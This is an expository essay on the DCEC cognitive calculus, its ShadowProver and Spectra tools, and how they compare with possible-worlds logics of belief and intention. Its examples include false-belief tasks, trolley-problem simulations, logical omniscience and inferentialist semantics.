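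The rules also exclude most cases of akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. Bringsjord and Giancola give a definition that goes back to Augustine. An akratic agent believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows that it can't do both. It does what it desires because the desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do, and later believes that it should have done its duty. Under the duty and acting rules, an agent does its duty if the duty is real and the agent believes that it is in the situation where the duty applies. An agent can therefore be akratic only if it is wrong about what it ought to do or doesn't believe that it is in that situation.

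Bringsjord and Giancola nevertheless think that a poorly engineered robot could be akratic, and they want to prevent this. They model a robot as a fixed base with added modules, each with its own body of knowledge. This model could allow akrasia if one module's desire can block an intention that the duty rule would derive from another module. But then the duty rule would no longer hold for the robot as a whole, and agent a would need to know how b's modules fit together before it could use b's duties to predict whether b will open the folder.

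## What has been proved by machine with such a calculus?

Agent a can use DCEC's rules to predict agent b only if a program can find the derivations, which we have so far written out by hand. The RAIR Lab's theorem prover, ShadowProver, finds such derivations with the help of an ordinary first-order prover. First-order provers are fast, but their logic has no operators for belief or intention.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, reject two ways around this. The first turns "believes" into a predicate, but the prover then substitutes equal terms for each other inside beliefs and derives the contradiction about the knife. The second describes the whole proof system in first-order logic, so that the prover derives statements about which formulas follow from which others. This gives correct results, but Govindarajulu and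 Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow".

### Shadowing

ShadowProver replaces every formula that begins with a mental operator by a single letter, its shadow. The same formula always gets the same letter. The RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page gives the procedure in three steps:

1. Replace the formulas with their letters, which leaves a first-order problem.
2. Give this problem to SNARK, a first-order prover.
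3. If SNARK finds no proof, apply the rules for the mental operators to the premises, add the results and start again.

The program stops without a proof when the rules produce nothing new. It calls itself on the contents of an agent's beliefs to work out what follows from them.

Suppose a wants to show that b will skip folder 2, from these premises:

1. B_b In(f, folder1)
2. B_b(In(f, folder1) → ¬In(f, folder2))
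3. B_b ¬In(f, folder2) → Skips(b, folder2)

In the first round, SNARK receives the premises p, q and r → Skips(b, folder2). It cannot derive r, so it fails. The program then derives ¬In(f, folder2) from the contents of lines 1 and 2 and adds B_b ¬In(f, folder2) to the premises. The letter r stands for this added formula, so SNARK finds the proof in the second round.

Now add the two premises that caused trouble when "believes" was a predicate:

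4. B_b In(f, loc(f))
5. loc(f) = folder2

SNARK would have to derive B_b In(f, folder2) from line 4, but it represents the two formulas as unrelated letters, s and t. It can't substitute folder2 for loc(f), because loc(f) does not occur in s. Reasoning inside b's beliefs doesn't help either, because b doesn't believe line 5. If it did, it would conclude that f is in folder 2, as it should.

This use of SNARK is safe because whatever it proves about the letters is true of any formulas they might stand for. But the letters don't show how the formulas are related. Govindarajulu and colleagues give the example of deriving that John believes "happy and smiling" from his believing "happy" and his believing "smiling". SNARK represents these as three separate letters, so the proof has to use the rule for belief.

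Quantifiers cause more difficulty. The natural way to write "b opens whichever folder it believes f is in" is ∀x(B_b In(f, x) → Opens(b, x)). The letter for B_b In(f, x) differs from the letter for B_b In(f, folder1), so SNARK can't match them. Letting the letter keep its variable, as in s(x), would make b open folder 2, because line 4 would become s(loc(f)) and line 5 would turn that into s(folder2). With plain letters, SNARK could also prove too much. "There is a folder that b believes f is in" and "b believes of every folder that f is in it" become ∃x s and ∀x s, which are equivalent because x no longer occurs in s. The published sketches don't explain how the program avoids this. It could fill in the names of the folders before replacing anything.

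### False-belief tasks

The first machine proofs in this family predate ShadowProver. *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology* describes an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs and automates parts of them while a person directs it. Bolander (2016) lists the result as Edd Hifeng, a character in the online world Second Life that could attribute beliefs about facts but not beliefs about beliefs. The work shows that rules for perception, knowledge, belief and events are enough to derive the right answer from who saw what, but it is weaker evidence that a program could do so unaided.

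Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, used ShadowProver to extend this to any depth. Each level of their task adds another hidden observer. For the moved file, the levels are:

- Level 1: b is offline, so B_a B_b in1.
- Level 2: b only seems to be offline and is reading the log, so B_b B_a B_b in1.
- Level 3: a has noticed this without b realising, so B_a B_b B_a B_b in1.

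At level 3, a knows that b knows where f is, and also knows that b thinks it has fooled a.

ShadowProver already had an operator for common knowledge, which covers unlimited nesting, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu adapted it for this purpose. To cover all levels at once, they use a computable version of an infinitary rule. Such a rule has infinitely many premises, here one for each level, so nobody can write out a complete proof. A computable version typically requires instead a program that can produce the proof for any given level.

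The two-page paper describes this as the first computational simulation of the task from level 3 upwards, including versions with quantifiers, such as beliefs about how many objects are in a box. It reports no run times and doesn't list the premises, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the prover did. The depth alone is not very impressive, because a possible-worlds model of level n needs only n + 1 worlds in a chain, and a program can check the nested belief by following n + 1 arrows. Finding a proof from rules is harder, but the paper gives no measure of how much harder.

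Peveler and colleagues used ShadowProver to reason about beliefs in a smart room where two people work with blocks A, B and C. The first person puts A on B, then moves it back to the table after the second has left. ShadowProver derives that the room and the first person believe A is on the table, while the second person believes it is still on B. The first person then replaces the goal that the second had set. When the second person comes back and tries to move a block, the room shows them the current goal next to the one they still have in mind. This takes about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays and several calls to the prover. Peveler and colleagues translated the questions into DCEC themselves and assumed that people in the room perceive everything there and people outside perceive nothing.

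### Planning to change someone's beliefs

The smart room also uses Spectra, a planner that extends an old method called STRIPS. In STRIPS, a state is a list of facts, and each action has lists of preconditions, facts to add and facts to delete. Spectra allows any DCEC formula in these lists and uses ShadowProver to check whether a state satisfies the preconditions or the goal. Peveler and colleagues say that a goal could be "Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table", but the run they report doesn't use this goal.

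Rozek and Bringsjord (2024) use *Spectra* to plan for a nested belief, in a fragment of DCEC that leaves out time. Agents a, b and c start in the left of two rooms, and each has a secret. The goal is for b to believe a's secret, for a to believe that b believes it, and for c not to believe it. Spectra finds two plans. Either c moves to the other room and a tells b the secret, or a and b move there and a tells b.

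The problem definition lists the effects of telling someone a secret: the hearer believes the secret, and the speaker believes that the hearer does. The planner doesn't work these out. The definition also states at the start that c doesn't believe the secret. DCEC's rules could hardly have derived this, since they give little basis for concluding that an agent lacks a belief. The example does show that Spectra can search through states that contain beliefs about beliefs.

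Suppose agent a uses Spectra to make agent b believe that f is in folder 2. Telling b this should delete b's old belief, B_b in1. But Spectra deletes formulas only by their exact form, so if the state also contains B_b(in1 ∧ ¬in3), ShadowProver can derive B_b in1 again. If b also believes that f is in only one folder, its beliefs are then contradictory, and Spectra will count any goal about b's beliefs as achieved. Rozek and Bringsjord warn that whoever writes a problem has to avoid contradictions.

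Spectra has no estimate of how close a state is to the goal, so it tries lower-cost plans first. It also limits the time for each call to the prover and treats a missing answer as a failure, so it can miss plans that exist. According to the RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition*, the lab is also working on the reverse problem of inferring an agent's goals from its actions. Agent a would need this to understand why b is opening folders.

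### The doctrine of double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's best-documented experiments test whether the prover can apply a moral principle that refers to intentions. Under the doctrine of double effect, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible if:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends some of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
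4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They leave out condition 5, which requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

They simulated two of the 19 trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues had used to study people's moral judgements. In both, a runaway trolley on track 1 will kill two people unless it is diverted or stopped. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a third person in front of it, which kills that person.

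| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking condition 4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permissible | not permissible |

Checking conditions 1 and 3 took 0.57 seconds in total for the two scenarios. Only condition 4 separates switching from pushing. To check it, the program removes every premise that mentions the third person and tests whether the two others still survive. In the switching scenario, the switch still diverts the trolley, so the third person's death is only a side effect. In the pushing scenario, nothing else stops the trolley, so the death counts as a means.

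This test detects whether the person is needed, rather than whether their death is needed. Its result also depends on the wording of the premises. Suppose the third person maintains the switch and the premises call it switch_of(P3), where P3 names that person. The program would remove every premise about the switch, find that the two people die, and conclude that switching uses the third person's death as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect".

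The printed formulas also contain slips. The formula for condition 4 keeps the premises that mention the third person and discards the others, the reverse of what the text describes. Condition 1 has an extra negation, so it requires that one can't prove the action is allowed. Condition 2 counts only what an action starts or ends. Switching starts one death and ends none, so it would score below zero. The program presumably compares the one death that results from switching with the two that result from not switching.

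Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied several of the inputs that decide the verdicts. They valued each death at −1 and everything else at 0, and set the threshold in condition 2 at 0.5. They also gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and the duty rule derives the agent's intention from it. They would have preferred the agent to work out this obligation itself, but people in the original experiments were also told that the aim was to save the pair. Condition 3 holds almost automatically because no premise gives the agent an intention to harm.

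The simulations also involve only one agent's mind. The predicate for "complies with the doctrine" isn't part of DCEC's language, so agent a can't use it to reason about whether b knows that an action is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to add it but expect difficulties, because its definition refers to what one can prove.

### Can the prover miss a proof?

Govindarajulu and colleagues said in 2019 that they had not yet proved their algorithm sound and complete. Because DCEC has no models, soundness here means that everything the algorithm proves has a derivation in the calculus, and completeness means that it proves every formula that has one.

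As sketched, the algorithm doesn't seem complete for DCEC. Suppose b has read one of two messages, so that either B_b in1 or B_b in2 is true, and a doesn't know which. Agent b also believes that if f is in either folder, the user hasn't deleted it. In either case, b believes the user hasn't deleted f, and DCEC allows this argument by cases because it includes all the rules of first-order logic. But the algorithm fails because neither B_b in1 nor B_b in2 is a premise on its own, so it has nothing to combine with b's other beliefs.

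Conditions 1 and 3 of the double-effect checks partly depend on the prover failing to show that the action is forbidden or that the agent intends harm. If such a proof exists and the prover misses it, the action passes.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also said that they couldn't compare ShadowProver directly with other provers because no similar system existed for DCEC, but that they planned to isolate fragments for which they could. Rozek and Bringsjord's 2024 paper describes ShadowProver as still under active development and includes neither a proof of completeness nor a comparison with other provers. A comparison seems feasible if restricted to belief. DCEC has no counterpart of axioms D, 4 and 5, so without its time indices its belief operator behaves much like the plain logic K. Thomas Raths and Jens Otten published a library of about 600 problems for quantified modal logics, including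 K, which other researchers have used to compare provers. Anyone trying this would first have to get ShadowProver running. According to its RAIR Lab repository, it needs Java 8 and may not work with newer versions, but according to the lab's page for *Spectra*, a planner that depends on ShadowProver, the planner won't compile on Java 8.

Several of the provers compared in this way translate possible worlds into higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and predicates as well as objects. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson worked out this translation and proved it sound and complete for quantified logics with many modal operators. A formula becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and a belief becomes a statement about the worlds the agent's arrows lead to. Existing higher-order provers can then search for a proof.

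The translation instead blocks substitution inside beliefs by making the location of f a function of the world. The equation loc(f, w0) = folder2 is then a fact about the actual world w0, while b's belief concerns loc(f, w1), which is folder1. Quantifiers need no special treatment, because the prover has access to the contents of every belief. Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used provers of this kind to analyse Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and one of them showed that Gödel's original axioms were inconsistent. Sebastian Reiche and Benzmüller later automated a logic of public announcements and common knowledge, and applied it to the wise men puzzle, in which each man works out the colour of a spot on his own forehead from the others' failure to work out theirs.

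Another advantage of these provers is that a companion program can search for a small countermodel when a formula isn't valid. If agent a asked whether B_a B_b in1 → B_a in1 is valid, it could receive the two-world model of the moved file. ShadowProver can only report that it found no proof, so a would not know whether the formula is invalid or the program missed a proof. But the translation needs a possible-worlds account of every operator, and DCEC provides none. To use these provers, someone would have to write one for obligation, intention and saying, and then show that it agrees with DCEC's rules.

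## What are the reasons for giving up possible worlds?

In the slides of their 2019 talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give two reasons why DCEC doesn't use possible worlds. They call possible worlds "not cognitively realistic", and they think that knowledge requires an argument or justification, which is hard to model with worlds. They don't object to using worlds for necessity and possibility. *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology* aims for "cognitively plausible inference rules" and prioritizes proofs that a machine can carry out over theorems about the logic itself. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) adds that cognitive calculi can express far more than standard possible-worlds semantics can interpret.

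The slides also contain a more general argument. To check that (p ∧ q) ↔ (q ∧ p) is always true, one uses the truth condition for "if", by which φ → ψ is true when, if φ is true, ψ is true. This condition itself contains "if", so the checker has to reason with an "if" that no truth condition has defined. This seems right, but it is no special reason to give up possible worlds for belief, because it applies equally to "and" and "if", for which DCEC keeps the usual truth conditions. It also applies to rules, because nobody can use modus ponens without grasping that one may infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ.

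### Logical omniscience

The complaint about cognitive realism has little force if it means that agents don't store worlds, since the worlds only describe their beliefs from outside. It is stronger when it concerns which beliefs the model gives b. Logical omniscience follows from the truth condition for belief, as Solaki (2017) shows in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*:

1. b believes each of φ1, ..., φn at w. Given.
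2. φ1, ..., φn are all true at every world that b considers possible. From 1, by the truth condition.
3. ψ is true at every world where φ1, ..., φn are all true. Given, because ψ follows from them.
4. ψ is true at every world that b considers possible. From 2 and 3.
5. b believes ψ at w. From 4, by the truth condition.

The derivation doesn't use any of the conditions on arrows, so it still works without D, 4 or 5. If n is zero, it shows that b believes every valid formula.

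Real agents do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Solaki gives the examples of a mathematician who knows the axioms of set theory but not all their consequences, and of players who can see the whole state of a game and still miss the winning move. Suppose that agent a protects a folder with a password made from the two prime factors of a large published number, and that agent b knows which number a used. The factors follow from the basic laws of arithmetic. In a possible-worlds model, if b believes those laws, b also believes what the password is. An agent a that relied on this model would wrongly predict that b can open the folder at once.

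Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962 and defended his rules. As Jago (2006) explains in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Hintikka held that it is indefensible for someone who knows p to deny knowing a consequence q, because some argument that they would accept leads from p to q. Jago shows that this test doesn't match the logic. Almost everyone accepts that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but the logic doesn't make everyone know it, because it isn't a truth of logic. The logic also applies to sentences that are too long for anyone to understand, although nobody would accept an argument that contains them. If the test only requires that a proof from p to q exists, it matches the logic exactly but merely repeats the rule it was meant to justify. In any case, a wants to predict what b will do, and b can fail to draw a conclusion whether or not the failure is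 defensible.

DCEC's closure rules have the same result, so b still gets the password. Govindarajulu and colleagues use a smaller calculus in which belief is closed only under resolution, which derives "φ or ψ" from "φ or χ" and "ψ or not χ". This excludes some trivial consequences, such as "p or q" from p, but still includes the ones that take a long calculation.

A rule is easier to restrict than a truth condition, however. One could let b believe only what it can prove from its beliefs in at most k steps, much like the rule that Peveler and colleagues mention. This isn't enough by itself, because DCEC's closure rule allows the new belief to have the same time as the old ones:

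1. B(b, t, Γ). Given.
2. B(b, t, φ). From 1, because φ has a proof from Γ in k steps.
3. B(b, t, ψ). From 1 and 2, because ψ has a proof from Γ and φ in another k steps.

By repeating this, b can complete a proof of any length in a single moment, so the rule must also require the new belief to come later than the old ones. Then b takes at most k steps per moment, and a can estimate how long the password will stay secure.

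This may be the best argument for using rules, since a proof has a length and a set of worlds doesn't. But the same conclusion can take five steps in one proof system and fifty in another, so the number of steps measures b's effort only if b reasons by similar rules. One can also limit effort in models. Solaki treats each step of reasoning as a move between worlds, and in another version makes each step use up resources.

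### Models without omniscience

The derivation of omniscience depends on the truth condition and on every world obeying the laws of logic. Logicians have changed both while still using models.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness logic in 1988. It gives each world a list of formulas that b is aware of. b explicitly believes φ if φ is on the list and true at every world b considers possible. The list can leave out the formula that states the password. One can interpret the list as the formulas b has time to check, or as those that contain only concepts b has. But the modeller has to supply the list, so awareness logic can describe b's limits but doesn't explain them.

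Hintikka later chose a different solution and allowed agents to consider impossible worlds. According to Jago, he argued in 1975 that people who haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know may have to take seriously some situations with hidden contradictions. If b believes p, and q follows from p, b may still consider an impossible world where p is true and q is false, so line 3 of the derivation fails.

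To keep impossible worlds from being arbitrary, Hintikka compared checking a sentence with nested quantifiers to drawing objects from an urn, one for each quantifier. In an ordinary world, each object goes back into the urn after it is drawn. In an impossible one, the urn's contents change, but only after more draws than agent b needs to check its own sentences, so b doesn't notice. This limits what b can conclude from complicated quantified sentences. But "and", "or" and "not" work normally in these worlds, so b still believes everything that follows by propositional logic, however long it would take to work out.

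Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief (1986) is closer to a cognitive calculus. It gives each agent a list of sentences and its own set of inference rules, and the agent believes whatever it can derive from its list with its rules. Suppose b believes that f is in folder 1 or folder 2, and then finds folder 1 empty. If b has no rule for eliminating alternatives, it won't conclude that f is in folder 2. DCEC uses the same notion of proof for all agents, so it needs further rules to represent such differences. Konolige's lists and rule sets are parts of a model in which formulas about belief are true or false. The rule sets restrict the kinds of inferences an agent can make but not the number, so an agent with a complete set of rules is again logically omniscient.

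Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four approaches: awareness, impossible worlds, listing what an agent knows, and algorithmic knowledge, which treats an agent as knowing φ if the algorithm it uses to answer questions returns yes for φ. They find that all four can represent the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved. Logical omniscience is therefore a good reason to give up the simplest possible-worlds account of belief, but a weak reason to give up models.

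### Equivalent contents

Logically equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds. If intending φ means that φ is true at all of an agent's intention worlds, then an agent that intends φ must also intend every formula equivalent to φ. Cao's neighbourhoods don't avoid this, because they are sets of worlds too.

This has odd results if an agent that intends two things together also intends each of them. Suppose b intends to send f to the user. Let *send* mean that b sends f and *delete* mean that b deletes it.

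1. I_b send. Given.
2. send ↔ (send ∧ (send ∨ delete)). True at every world.
3. I_b (send ∧ (send ∨ delete)). From 1 and 2, because b intends any equivalent formula.
4. I_b (send ∨ delete). From 3, because b intends each part of what it intends.

According to line 4, b would be doing something it intended if it deleted f without sending it. The legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the same puzzle about commands in 1941. If someone tells you to post a letter, it seems wrong to infer that they have told you to post it or burn it. The same steps work for any consequence of what b intends, so unless we give up one of the two principles, an agent must intend every consequence of what it intends.

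DCEC has no closure rule for intention, so the derivation stops at line 1. But this also blocks good inferences. If b intends to copy f and then close the folder, a can't derive that b intends to close the folder, or even that b intends the same two things listed in a different order. For belief, DCEC has the opposite problem, because its closure rule makes b believe everything equivalent to what it already believes.

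A notion of content finer than sets of worlds but coarser than formulas seems better for intention. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* objects to treating content as only a set of worlds, and uses a theory that keeps the worlds but adds subject matter. *Send* and *send ∧ (send ∨ delete)* are true at the same worlds, but only the longer formula is about deleting, so b can intend one without the other. "Copy and close" and "close and copy" have the same worlds and the same subject matter, so they count as one intention.

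### Where do the arrows come from?

Wooldridge, who worked on verifying agents' messages, raised an objection in 2000 that is specific to software. An engineer with b's code and a copy of its memory can see that b has an entry for f with the value "folder 1". But to say what b believes in a possible-worlds model, the engineer also needs b's accessibility relation, and nothing in the running program determines which worlds are accessible. Wooldridge called a logic computationally grounded if one can interpret its formulas directly in terms of a program's states, and he found that most belief-desire-intention logics aren't.

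A definition that uses possible worlds can be grounded. Wooldridge's definition of knowledge, which he used to check messages, is grounded because its arrows lead to the states that match b's memory. But the actual state is always one of these, so whatever b knows in this sense is true, and the definition cannot represent b's false belief about f.

In 1993, Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham suggested defining belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. Suppose b assumes that nobody moves files while it is offline. Then b believes φ if φ is true in all the states that match its memory and fit this assumption. In all of those states f is in folder 1, so b believes that f is there, which is the right result. But the engineer has to work out what b is assuming, which may not be written anywhere in the code.

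Inference rules don't remove the difficulty either. DCEC's rules derive knowledge and belief from perception, but the engineer still has to decide what counts as agent b perceiving something. The rules are easy to connect to a program only if the program stores formulas and reasons with them.

For such programs, Emiliano Lorini showed in 2018 how to compute the arrows. A state consists of the facts and, for each agent, a belief base, which is a set of formulas that the agent has stored. An arrow for b leads from the present state to every state in which all the formulas in b's base are true. Write E_b φ for "φ is in b's base". After the move, the state might be:

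- The facts: in2.
- a's base: in2, E_b in1.
- b's base: in1, E_a in1.

b's arrows lead to the states where f is in folder 1 and a's base contains in1. So b believes that f is in folder 1 and that a believes the same. Agent a's arrows lead to states where f is in folder 2 and b's base contains in1, so a is right about both the file and b. The engineer can read all of this from the agents' memories.

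Belief bases also allow two notions of belief. Agent b explicitly believes the formulas in its base, and implicitly believes whatever is true at every state that its arrows reach. Only implicit belief is omniscient. Explicit belief can include one of two equivalent formulas without the other. This answers the objections about omniscience, equivalent contents and grounding while keeping models.

### Knowledge and reasons

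A lucky belief is the easiest way to test the claim about justification. Suppose that after a moved f to folder 2, the user moved it back while b was still offline. When b comes back online, it believes that f is in folder 1, which is true only by luck. Most philosophers would deny that b knows it, and Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. A possible-worlds model can represent b's lack of knowledge with an arrow to a world where f is somewhere else, but the arrow doesn't represent the reason for it.

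DCEC does better here if default conclusions count only as beliefs. Then b can't derive that it knows where f is, because its belief rests on the default assumption that nobody moved f, and the derivation shows this. But the formula K(b, t, φ) doesn't include a reason, so a can't use it to state that b knows where f is because b read the log. Sergei Artemov's justification logic has formulas for "r is a reason for φ". Melvin Fitting gave it models that combine possible worlds with a record of evidence, so a logic can represent reasons without giving up possible worlds.

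In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu respond to Gettier's cases by keeping the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but letting knowledge be as weak or strong as the belief it contains. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, which is true only because Brown happens to be there. On their account, Smith knows this, but only weakly. By the same reasoning, b weakly knows where f is. If so, b's luck is no different from ordinary weak knowledge, and there is much less point in requiring a justification.

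### Are rules easier to extend?

*Learning Ex Nihilo* describes DCEC as one of a family of calculi that are easy to extend, and ShadowProver lets users add their own rules. The 2020 version by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues also allows rules that are not deductive, such as reasoning by analogy. For example, if agent c is similar to b and looked in the trash after finding a folder empty, a could infer that b will probably do the same. There is no obvious way to express such a rule as a condition on arrows.

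But without models, it is harder to tell whether a new rule makes a logic inconsistent. When a logic has models, a single model in which all the axioms and rules hold shows that the extended system is consistent. Otherwise, one has to show that none of the infinitely many possible derivations ends in a contradiction. For example, conclusions by analogy would lead to the same contradiction as DCEC's default assumptions if the rule for knowledge closure counted them as proofs.

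Bringsjord and Govindarajulu support their prover's design with a theorem that any inference by mechanically checkable rules has a counterpart in first-order logic. The prover can therefore handle any such rules in principle, but the theorem also holds for rules that contradict one another.

The claim about expressive power is partly right. The usual possible-worlds models don't cover a rule whose premise is about provability itself, such as whether something can be proved within k steps. But possible worlds can handle everything in the example from their 2019 slides, in which Jones intends to convince Smith that Jones believes the cat would settle on the mat if someone let it out. This example combines an intention, an act of communication, two beliefs and a conditional about what would happen. The standard account of such conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, uses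 possible worlds. Roughly, the cat would settle on the mat if it does so in the worlds most like the actual one in which someone lets it out.

### Does a proof explain itself?

Govindarajulu and colleagues require that a system reasoning about ethics be able to present its reasoning in a form people can check and understand. A proof meets this requirement quite well. If a predicts that b will open folder 1, the proof shows that a relied on two premises: that b saw the user put f there, and that nothing has moved it since. A user who knows that b has been reading the log can then point this out.

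This is an argument for producing proofs, not for giving up models, since KD45 has both models and several systems of readable proofs. Provers that translate belief into statements about worlds are at a disadvantage here, because their proofs refer to worlds and arrows instead of what agent b saw. Still, a proof in any of these systems only explains how agent a reached its conclusion. It explains b's behaviour only if b reasoned in a similar way.

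Models have the advantage when agent a has to explain why it did not reach a conclusion, because a can point to a countermodel, such as the two-world model.

### Showing that an agent does not intend something

Take the earlier case in which fetching f locks everyone else out of it. Agent a knows that b intends to fetch f and expects the lock, but not whether b intends the lock. Let *has* mean that b has f, and *locked* that nobody else can use it. Consider two models that agree about b's beliefs and differ only in its intention worlds:

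- Model 1 has one intention world, in which *has* and *locked* are both true.
- Model 2 has that world and another one, in which *has* is true and *locked* is false.

I_b *has* is true in both models, but I_b *locked* is true only in model 1. Since both models fit everything that a knows, a can't tell whether b intends the lock.

Model 2 is a countermodel to the claim that b intends the lock. If the proof system is sound, one countermodel shows that the claim can't be proved from what a knows. An unsuccessful proof search doesn't show this, because the prover may have stopped too early. But the countermodel doesn't show that b lacks this intention. To show that, a needs a model that it has reason to think describes b correctly, such as one computed from a complete list of what b has stored. Such a model settles every question about what b does and doesn't intend.

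There are therefore three claims that a could make, each weaker than the one before it:

- ¬I_b *locked* follows from what a knows.
- I_b *locked* doesn't follow from what a knows.
- The prover hasn't found a proof of I_b *locked*.

The doctrine of double effect requires that the agent not intend any bad effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write this condition with the sign ⊬, which requires only that the premises not prove an intention to cause the bad effect. This is the second claim, and their program can at best establish the third. An agent then passes if the premises contain no information about its intentions. For example, b passes if they include nothing about whether it wants to lock others out.

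A time limit on the prover would make this worse, especially when the evidence of a harmful intention is complicated. The condition that harm isn't a means to the good effect also depends on the absence of a proof, because an effect counts as a means when one can prove that the good effect fails without the things involved. The program can try to prove that the good effect still occurs without them, but this rules out a proof of the opposite only if the premises are consistent, which again requires that no proof of a contradiction exists.

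Requiring a proof that the agent doesn't intend the harm would be safer. But no rule of DCEC lets one derive that an agent lacks an intention, so almost no action would pass. One could add the assumption that an agent intends only what is on a given list. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to use their test both to build new agents and to check existing ones. The assumption is reasonable for an agent whose designers store its intentions in such a list, but much riskier when agent a draws up the list for agent b from what it has seen b do.

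In their 2019 slides, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord handle missing beliefs in another way. They define a structure as a set of plain facts plus a further structure for each agent. A plain formula is true in a structure if one can prove it from the set, B_b φ is true if φ is true in b's structure, and a negated formula that isn't plain is true if the formula it negates is not. For the moved file, the main set contains in2 and b's set contains in1. Since in2 isn't provable from in1, B_b in2 is false and ¬B_b in2 is true. They suggest that intentions could have separate structures of the same kind, so that one could also show that an intention is absent.

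These structures serve as models, although they contain formulas in place of worlds. They can provide countermodels only if the rules are sound for them. The slides argue for soundness in a small system whose only mental operator is belief, and leave the other operators for later. The argument assumes that if "φ or ψ" is true in a structure, then φ is true or ψ is true. This fails when the set contains only in1 ∨ in2, from which one can prove neither in1 nor in2. The argument works if one always evaluates the plain part of a disjunction as a single formula. Even then, b believes everything provable from its set, so the password problem remains.

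## Can inference rules alone fix what belief means?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's structures look a lot like models, although the RAIR Lab describes cognitive calculi as having "purely inferential semantics". The phrase refers to the idea that the rules for using a word can give it its meaning. This idea goes back to the logician Gerhard Gentzen, who in the 1930s gave each connective two kinds of rules. An introduction rule states when one may infer a formula containing the connective, and an elimination rule states what one may infer from it. The rules for "and" are:

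- Introduction: from φ and ψ, infer φ ∧ ψ.
- Elimination: from φ ∧ ψ, infer φ, and likewise infer ψ.

Gentzen remarked that introduction rules act as definitions and that elimination rules only draw out their consequences. Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz developed this into a theory of meaning. Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Base-extension Semantics for Modal Logic*, summarise Dummett's version, in which a proof is valid if fixed operations can turn it into one without detours. For example, combining φ and ψ into φ ∧ ψ and then inferring φ from that is a detour.

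### Tonk

Not every pair of rules defines something. In 1960, the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk", with these rules:

- Introduction: from φ, infer φ tonk ψ.
- Elimination: from φ tonk ψ, infer ψ.

With tonk, b could find f in folder 2 and prove that it is in folder 1:

1. in2. Given.
2. in2 tonk in1. From 1, by introduction.
3. in1. From 2, by elimination.

The same three lines can be used to derive anything from anything. Prior took this to show that rules alone can't create a meaning. The usual reply is that a connective's introduction and elimination rules have to match, a requirement Dummett called harmony. The elimination rule should let one derive no more than the introduction rule required. To test this, one checks whether a proof still works without the detour of introducing a connective and immediately eliminating it. Anyone who introduces φ ∧ ψ and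 then derives φ from it already had a proof of φ, so that detour can be removed. But line 2 above depends only on a proof of in2, not on a proof of in1, so the detour through tonk can't be removed.

Rules can also be too weak. If the only elimination rule for "and" let us derive φ from "φ and ψ", we would need ψ to introduce "φ and ψ" but could never derive ψ from it. In 1962, Nuel Belnap suggested a different test, that adding a new word shouldn't let us derive new conclusions that don't contain it. Tonk fails this test too, because in1 follows from in2 only once we add tonk.

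### Testing DCEC's rules for belief

In DCEC, one can infer that b believes φ on any of these grounds:

- b knows φ, for example by perceiving it or because it is common knowledge.
- b already believes formulas from which one can prove φ.
- φ is "a believes ψ", and a has told b that ψ.

From the fact that b believes φ, one can infer:

- b believes whatever one can prove from φ and b's other beliefs.
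- b intends to do its duty, if φ describes a situation in which b has a duty and b believes it has that duty.

The first of these only leads to more beliefs. The second leads out of b's beliefs to what b intends, and so to what b does. Let *job* be b's duty to open folder 1 if f is there. Leaving out the times:

1. K_b in1. Given.
2. K_b job. Given.
3. job. From 2, by truth.
4. B_b in1 and B_b job. From 1 and 2, by knowing.
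5. K_b I_b open. From 3 and 4, by the duty rule.

Neither the premises nor the conclusion contains "believes", but every proof must use it, because only the duty rule produces intentions and that rule requires beliefs. Belief therefore fails Belnap's test. This is much less serious than the problem with tonk, since the conclusion is sensible and a second duty rule that starts from knowledge would let the proof go through without belief. But it shows that the rules for belief, duty and intention depend on each other, whereas Gentzen's rules for "and" mention no other connective and can be judged on their own.

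The rules also fail in the other direction. If the introduction rules define belief, then anyone who believes φ must have one of the grounds in the first list, and whatever follows from all of those grounds should follow from the belief. But whatever b knows is true, as is anything provable from it, so the rules can only give b true beliefs unless it relies on what someone told it or on a default assumption. In the moved-file example, b's false belief comes from the default that nothing has moved f, but a bug that writes the wrong folder into b's index could give b the same belief. One can add this belief to DCEC as a premise, but then it has none of the grounds that were supposed to define it. DCEC's rules seem to describe how a well-functioning agent acquires beliefs without defining what a belief is.

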